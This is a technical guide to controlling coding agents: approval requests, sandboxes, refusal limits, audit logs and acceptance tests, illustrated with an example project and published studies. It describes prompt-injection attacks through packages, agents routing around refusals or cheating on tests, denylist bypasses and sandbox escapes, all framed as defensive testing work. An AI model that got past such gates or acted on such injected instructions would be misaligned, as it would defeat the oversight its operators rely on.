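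Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a script, Makefile or compiled program secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each with a harmless twin that used the same command. When a reviewing model had the full conversation but no report, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 1.0% of the twins. Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks in which harm occurred from 62.7% to 6.9%. However, the team ran that classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

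Wu and colleagues evaluated their own system, and their tests included no attacker who adapts to it, such as one whose program detects the trial run and delays its harm. Restoring the snapshot also can't undo anything that has left the container. The approach looks practical for unit tests, which need no network, since each approval took about three seconds. The integration test would need its disposable database inside the snapshot.

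Willison, a programmer who writes often about agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that it allowed in the tester study. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He gives the example of a package whose test instructions tell the agent to first fetch files with a malicious tool. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent such an attack and prefers to limit what the agent can reach. In the orders project, the controller's separate installation profile does this by keeping the source code away from packages while they are online.

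### What an approval request must show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

For the database connection, the controller could show this request (the format is only an illustration):

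```
REQUEST 48
Why you are being asked:  the sandbox blocked port 5432 on this machine
Command:                  ["pytest", "tests/integration"]
Folder:                   /work/orders
Adds:                     connection to port 5432 on this machine
Ends:                     when this command ends
Changed this session:     orders/pages.py, tests/conftest.py
Agent's explanation:      "The test needs the local database."
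```

[Allow once]   [Refuse]   [Show changed files]
```

The first line gives the controller's own reason. Joshi requires this to come before the agent's explanation because the model can describe a dangerous command calmly. The person can see from the changed files that the command isn't quite the one they approved an hour ago. The harness should display invisible characters and characters that reverse the text direction as codes, so that they can't disguise the command, and it should let the person scroll to the end of a long command.

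Each request needs its own number, and the controller should reject an answer whose number is unknown or already used. If the controller tracked only "the current request", a click meant for a harmless test could approve an installation request that had just replaced it. If the user stops the agent, the controller withdraws all open requests and refuses later answers to them.

A controller also shouldn't make risky requests too easy to approve. One option in Joshi's catalogue allows one-tap approval only for requests without a warning, and allows only refusal from a notification on a locked device. When a person is present but slow to answer, the harness can send one reminder and keep waiting. Approving automatically after a timeout would be dangerous, and refusing automatically would wrongly indicate to the agent that the person had made a decision.

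### When nobody is there to answer

In an unattended run, a request for a person's approval could wait forever. Under Joshi's rule, the controller immediately refuses any such request and tells the agent that nobody is present. A reviewing model can still answer the requests that the team has assigned to it.

To apply this rule, the controller should determine for each turn whether a person is present, based on what started the turn. A turn counts as attended only if a person's message started it, rather than a schedule, another agent or a notice from the harness. If the harness marks the whole conversation as attended after one human message, a continuation that starts automatically six hours later wrongly runs with that person's authority.

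A scheduled task may also start in a different mode from the programmer's own sessions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode as of 12 November 2026. At that date, `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code non-interactively, and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, started in manual mode. A team should therefore set the mode explicitly for an unattended run and test it with a request that needs approval. In Codex, Auto-review has nothing to review if the approval policy is set to "never", because that policy produces no requests.

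Someone should be able to check afterwards what an unattended agent did and why. As of May 2026, Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions and tool results to an organization's logging system. At OpenAI, a second agent uses these logs to investigate alerts and passes its findings to the security team. The record should include refusals as well as approvals, because repeated refusals can explain why a test has no result.

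### What a refusal says and when the run stops

The agent reads every refusal and uses it to choose its next step. If the message is only "denied", the agent may retry or look for a way around it. Joshi requires each refusal to name its source, such as a person, a rule, a safety check or the absence of anyone to ask, and to state that the action did not happen. For the missing package in an overnight run, the message might be:

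```
NOT RUN: pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
Refused by: the controller. A new package needs a person's approval,
and nobody is present.
Nothing was installed. Do not replace the package or try another source.
Continue with the unit tests and report the integration test as
"could not run".
```

The last sentence gives the agent an honest way to finish. In Matter's experiments, agents cheated least when they had both a direct rule and a way to report the problem. After a denial, Codex similarly tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, and to continue only with a safer alternative or stop and ask. An agent can still ignore such messages, so the controller also needs a limit on refusals.

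Claude Code's auto mode stops after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. It then returns to manual approval in an interactive session, or ends the process in a run without an interface. As of May 2026, Codex interrupts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Both products need the second limit because one approval resets the count of consecutive denials. If every sixth request were denied, an agent would never reach either limit in Codex, but it would reach Claude Code's session limit after 120 requests.

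At auto mode's measured false-block rate of 0.4%, an honest agent would be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 reviewed commands. If the errors were independent, the chance of any three consecutive harmless commands all being blocked would be about one in 16 million (0.004³). In practice, errors cluster because an agent often follows a blocked command with a similar one. At the 31.9% rate from Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, three consecutive harmless actions would all be blocked about 3% of the time, again assuming independence. Neither company explains how it chose its numbers, and Joshi treats the right limit as an open question.

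When a session returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, the person gets its most doubtful requests, perhaps after hours with nothing to review. The harness should first show them the blocked actions and the reasons for the blocks. Otherwise, they see only the next request and may approve it as routine.

### Assigning requests in the orders project

The team can decide in advance who answers each kind of request:

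| Request | When a person is present | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the disposable database for one test | Reviewing model | Reviewing model |
| Install a package that nobody has approved | Person | Refuse |
| Run a test outside the sandbox | Person, every time | Refuse |
| Read the staging password | Refuse | Refuse |

A reviewing model can answer the first request because a wrong approval would expose only test data. Installing a new package or running a test outside the sandbox could do far more damage, so both justify interrupting someone. The permission floor blocks the last request before it reaches anyone. During the day, the programmer therefore has few questions to answer. Overnight, the integration test can reach its database, but if nobody has approved the missing package, the installation waits until morning and the test can't run without it.

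## Testing the gate and the sandbox

The orders project now has a permission floor, command rules, a sandbox profile and a plan for who answers each approval request. A mistake in any of them can stay hidden for months. For example, if the controls mistakenly let an agent read the staging password, the team may not find out until an agent tries to read it. The team should test these controls before relying on them, and again after every change.

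Most tests should replace the model with a script, so that the controller receives each forbidden request exactly as the team wrote it. A real model might decline to make the request, which would leave the controller untested. The team also needs a throwaway copy of the project, with fake passwords and a test server in place of the internet.

### The acceptance procedure

1. List every route by which the agent can cause an effect, including the shell, file tools, MCP servers, hooks, helper agents and processes that outlive their command. Pass if every route has a control that checks or blocks it and a test that uses it.
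2. Test every combination of rule, mode and hook answer. Pass if the strictest verdict wins each time.
3. Generate near-variants of every command form that the rules allow. Pass if no variant that should need approval runs without it.
4. Start a shell inside the sandbox and try to reach each denied file, folder, socket and network address, including by renaming or linking. Pass if every attempt fails and a separate record shows no effect.
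5. With the agent's authority, try to change the rules, saved grants, sandbox profile and log, using every tool in every mode. Pass if nothing changes.
6. Run a fixed set of ordinary tasks. Pass if all of them finish within the agreed number of approval requests.
7. Save every verdict, and compare the full set after each change to the rules, harness or operating system. Pass if a person has approved every difference.

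The later tests can cover only what is on the list in step 1, so a program should generate that list where possible. Joshi uses a test that goes through the harness's register of tools and fails if any tool lacks a declared check. When a developer adds a tool that takes a file path under an unusual name, this test fails until someone decides how to handle it.

The team should also plant a mistake, such as a missing deny rule, in a copy of the controller to check that the tests can fail. When Joshi planted three changes in his engine, they made 35, 8 and 16 of about 40 recorded situations fail. He had also found that nobody was running the tests for one of the two ways his harness could run. The default test run covered only the other, so failures went unnoticed while every check passed.

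### Finding effects that bypass a control

A control may check fewer routes than its users assume. To measure this, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths from an agent to an effect and compare eight designs, from no control at all to a control in the kernel. Their tool first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check, and then tests a running system:

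1. The tool requests an action that the policy must deny. It continues only after the control refuses and records the refusal.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness without a model, so that every run is the same.
3. A separate sensor records what the kernel did.
4. The tool compares the two records and classifies each action. "Checked" means that the control evaluated it, "prevented" means that something outside the policy blocked it, and "bypassed" means that neither happened.

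Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, used the network or read credentials directly.

| Where the control sits | What it checked | What bypassed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | HTTP tool calls | Local tool calls and all eight direct actions |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | All seven tool calls | Six direct actions; the block prevented the other two |
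| The harness's own checks, with or without a gateway | All seven tool calls | All eight direct actions |
| Kernel, using a control called ActPlane | Seven direct actions, one of which it denied | All seven tool calls and one network message |

Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gave the controls more information about each call but didn't cover any more actions. A kernel control covered almost exactly the actions that the harness's checks missed. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test the kernel control and the harness's checks together, but based on these results, the combination should cover 14 of the 15 actions.

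The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis, not measurement. The tool also measures only whether a control evaluates an action, so a policy that allows everything could get a perfect score. Test runners pose a further problem because Toyoda and colleagues count a subprocess's actions as covered by the check on the call that started it, provided the subprocess ends with that call. One decision about `pytest tests/unit` therefore covers the thousands of file operations that follow. The orders team should count an effect as checked only if a control could have stopped that effect. In a test run, that control is usually the sandbox.

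### Combinations and near-variants

The table of combinations in step 2 grows quickly, but a program can generate it. Suppose a command can match an allow, ask or deny rule, or no rule at all. The harness has four modes, a hook can return allow, ask, deny or nothing, and an automatic checker either flags the command as dangerous or doesn't. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 cases. A deny rule matches in 32 of them and the hook returns deny in 32, with eight in both groups, so 56 cases must end in a refusal whatever the mode.

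The expected answers depend on the harness. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, applies the last rule that matches, so its tests must also try the rules in different orders. OpenHands, another open-source agent, runs several risk checks and takes the worst result, counting a crashed check as high risk. A team should add crashed hooks to its own table, since a crash that counts as "allow" would disable the hook's protection.

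Joshi generates the near-variants in step 3 by inserting control characters and unusual spaces at every word boundary of each approved form, which produces hundreds of strings per form. This addresses a fault that a review had found in his harness. After someone loosened a rule, the command reader and the shell separated words at different characters, so the reader could approve a different command from the one the shell would run. The two-reader design described earlier limits this kind of fault, but only if someone retests the strict reader each time a rule is loosened.

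### Why ordinary tasks belong in a security test

A control can block every attack in a test and still be unusable. In one change to his harness, Joshi hid credential files from commands and file tools, and the change passed a security review. A second review then tried ordinary work and found three failures:

- An agent working in a subfolder couldn't read the environment file at the root of its own repository.
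- The harness refused to work in a linked checkout (a second working copy of a repository) because the project included a settings file for a package registry.
- Projects stored under a hidden or synchronised folder lost access to their own environment files.

The change had treated two kinds of secret alike. Login keys and cloud credentials sit in fixed places that a project's tests don't need. An environment file is suspicious only because of its name, and many projects need one to run. The security review missed this difference because it measured only what the change blocked. Joshi's rule is now to hide the fixed places from every tool in every mode, though his own harness doesn't yet do this. The rule treats access to a project's own environment file as a choice with drawbacks either way.

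Failures like these are a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because a programmer whose tests won't run may switch the sandbox off. For the orders project, the ordinary tasks should include running the unit tests from a subfolder, linting with a cold cache, building the front end, running the integration test against its disposable database and committing a change. The team should choose the tasks before it designs a new restriction, or it may pick ones that the restriction happens to allow.

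Comparing old and new verdicts catches many of these failures early. Joshi keeps a table of thousands of permission verdicts and reruns it after each change. Someone has to approve each changed verdict and link it to the decision behind it. A reviewing model may answer the same request differently on different days, so the team should compare its verdict rates over many repeats instead of single answers.

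### One builder's test of his own harness

Joshi's catalogue is the most detailed attempt so far to turn a harness's design into tests. It describes 30 decisions in six groups: how a turn runs, failures, the prompt, stored state, permissions, and what the person sees. Each entry gives the options and their drawbacks, a rule that should always hold, the cases that break it, and a test. The rules contain 83 clauses, of which Joshi marks 56 as tested, 12 as believed, and 15 as open, meaning unresolved or found false in his own harness. "Tested" means a test had passed in that harness at some point. He took the marks from his notes without rerunning everything.

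He also applied a 30-item checklist to the harness, a private desktop application called Crewroom. Eleven items held, 14 did not and five were untested. Nine of the items concern permissions:

| Permission item | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals come before modes, hooks and approval requests | Failed |
| A command runs without approval only after an exact reading | Failed |
| The sandbox also blocks renames, links and parent folders | Untested |
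| Every tool hides login credentials | Failed |
| An unattended turn refuses anything that needs a person | Held |
| Extensions gain no rights before the user trusts the folder | Held |
| Approval requests show the harness's own reason first | Untested |
| The model can't write grants, and refusals name their source | Held |
| The harness marks outside text as data | Failed |

This is weak evidence about harnesses in general. One person built the product, wrote the checklist, set the scoring rule and did the scoring, and no second rater checked the results. He used a scripted model in a mode with no user present, and ran most scenarios once. For the failed permission items he published only the verdict, to protect his users, so readers can't judge how serious the faults are. He also scored strictly, failing an item on a single counterexample, and the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations.

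The failures are still more convincing than the passes, because an author has little reason to invent faults in his own product. The pass for unattended turns doesn't show that the harness can tell them from attended ones. Nobody was present in any run, so a harness that always refused such requests would also have passed.

The failed items had already been through many narrower tests. For credentials, Joshi had checked every tool that takes a path, tried lists of file-name variants, and run common tools in a fake home folder. All of these checks passed, but they tested each rule separately and did not confirm that the rules worked together. An acceptance test therefore has to run the whole harness as its users will run it.

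Two of the other failures affect verification commands directly. A command with a three-second limit kept running until it finished, even though the harness had reported that it timed out. When Joshi stopped a 30-second command after four seconds, the harness reported it as aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three runs. The orders team should set a short limit on a test that writes to a file every second, and check that the writing stops when the limit expires.

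### Eleven harnesses with different protections

A test suite written for one harness will not fit another, because developers put their protection in different places. Barbaste and colleagues compared the July 2026 source code of eleven coding harnesses. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code had an optional sandbox. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, a very small research harness, could run commands in containers. Hermes, an open-source agent, relied on the user's chosen environment for isolation, so commands run on the local machine had none. The other five had no built-in sandbox.

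Some of these developers had worked on rules instead. Hermes always refuses twelve kinds of destructive command, even in its most permissive mode, and fixes that mode's setting at startup so that injected instructions can't change it later. But inside a container, it skips its other checks for dangerous commands unless the user has connected a folder from the host. Hermes can therefore treat the same request differently in different environments on one machine, so a team has to test every environment it uses. The developers of Pi, a minimal open-source harness, deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

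The study describes code without testing it, so it can't show whether any of these protections work. Reading source code also produces mistakes. The April edition named the wrong language for Codex's rule files, and three of the study's general observations needed substantial revision after one quarter. A team should therefore record the harness version with every test result and apply step 7 to every update.

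### Research that rarely compares defences

Published results can't replace these tests. In the July 2026 review, Rashidi sorted 39 papers on execution security into 17 categories. Five papers propose ways to isolate an agent, and six propose access controls. None of the eleven compares its mechanism with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so a team with limited time can't tell from these papers whether to improve its sandbox or its rules first.

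The papers that propose defences are also mostly separate from those that measure failures. One exception is Agent-Sentry, a monitor that learns an agent's normal pattern of actions. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs continue. But none of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defence against the command-denylist bypasses that ShellSieve collected. Rashidi suggests doing so, and the same collection would suit step 3. For step 4, the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench provides deliberately weakened containers, though these test how well a model can escape, not whether the team's own sandbox holds.

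Real attackers have found faults that developers' own tests missed. Rashidi reports that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The rules excluded modes without permission checks and required an attack to cross a real security boundary.

Rashidi worked alone on his review, did not repeat any experiment and did not claim that his search was complete. Eight of the 17 categories contain only one paper each, and he infers several of the gaps from missing citations. Still, his finding that isolation and access control have no shared benchmark is easy to check against the papers he lists.

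### Five measures to keep

No single number shows whether the controls work, because a team can improve any one of these at the expense of another:

- Share of effects checked: checked and prevented effects, divided by all effects that the agent attempted.
- False refusals: harmless commands that the gate, the reviewing model or the sandbox stopped, divided by all harmless commands.
- Missed dangerous actions: dangerous actions that took effect, divided by all that the test attempted.
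- Added delay: the extra time per command, with time spent waiting for a person kept separate.
- Approval requests per task.

A controller that refuses everything misses no dangerous actions but makes many false refusals. One that asks for approval of everything might score well on both measures, but only if people read every request. The team should also record which control stopped each dangerous action, because a gate that allows a command it should have refused has a fault even if the sandbox then stops the command.

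Scripted requests are enough to measure the gate and the sandbox, but measuring approval requests per task requires runs with a real model, because the number depends on what the model does. Those runs should include vague tasks. In a benchmark that Rashidi describes, removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorized to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The studies of auto mode found that the reviewing model's error rates also differ between clear and ambiguous tasks, so the team should report error rates separately for each type.

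### What the log must contain

When a command does damage, someone has to find out what the agent requested, why the controller allowed it and what happened next. The log needs the gate's four inputs: the tool, its arguments, the recorded state and the policy. It also needs any answer from a person or reviewing model, the limits that applied, and the result. For the database connection, the record might look like this (the format is only an illustration):

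```
request    48, in a turn that the user started
call       shell: ["pytest", "tests/integration"] in /work/orders
state      default mode; user present; no grants in force
policy     SHA-256 91c4...; controller version 3.2
verdict    ask: the command needs port 5432
answer     reviewing model: allow, 14:02:09
limits     profile orders-tests (SHA-256 a07e...) plus port 5432
started    14:02:11, process 8841
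ended      14:02:40, exit code 1, no blocked operations
grant      withdrawn 14:02:40
previous   SHA-256 c2f0...
```

As with grants, the controller should log the request and the decision before the command starts, then add the result afterwards under the same number. The hashes identify the exact policy and profile if the team keeps the old versions. If a replay of the recorded inputs gives a different verdict, the code has changed or the log is incomplete. The log should contain the names of environment variables but not their values, which may include passwords that someone could steal.

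Toyoda and colleagues attach an identifier to each tool call, which the control must include in its own record. The kernel's record lacks this identifier, so they match its entries to actions using other details, such as the action's target. They treat a control's own record as a claim that needs confirming. This matters most for refusals, because a "denied" log entry doesn't prove that the action never happened.

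The log also has to reveal tampering. In Madatha's control system, each entry holds a time, action, user, working directory and details, together with a hash. Madatha calls this log hash-chained, but the published verification code checks each line only against its own hash. It would notice a careless edit. It would not notice a deleted line, or an edited line with a newly calculated hash. In a real chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

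hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record *i* and H is the hash function. Deleting or changing a record in the middle breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can still recalculate every hash or cut off the last few records, so the controller should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere the agent's account can't write.

### A scorecard for the orders project

All the figures in this table are illustrative. The team sets the limits in the last column before the first run.

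| Measure | First run | After repairs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects checked or prevented | 388 of 400 (97%) | 400 of 400 (100%) | 100% |
| Ordinary tasks finished | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Harmless commands refused | 9 of 500 (1.8%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | At most 1% |
| Dangerous actions that took effect | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| Median delay added per command | 40 ms | 45 ms | At most 100 ms |
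| Approval requests per task | 3.1 | 1.2 | At most 2 |

The 12 unchecked effects and both dangerous actions came from a local MCP server that ran tests outside the sandbox. The team moved the server into a container with the same limits as the tests, which added the extra 5 ms.

The three unfinished tasks failed because the profile hides every file that ends in `.env`, including `tests/test.env`, which holds harmless test settings. The same rule caused seven of the nine false refusals. The team renamed that file and kept the rule. In the other two, the reviewing model refused a connection to the disposable database. These two refusals remain but are within the limit.

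Most approval requests had been for `rm -rf build`. An exact allow rule for that command removed 38 of the 62 requests across the 20 tasks.

With 0 misses in 60 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5% (3/60), if the cases were independent and typical of real dangers. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 varied cases without a miss. Rerunning the same 60 would add almost no evidence about the gate, because it gives identical requests identical verdicts.
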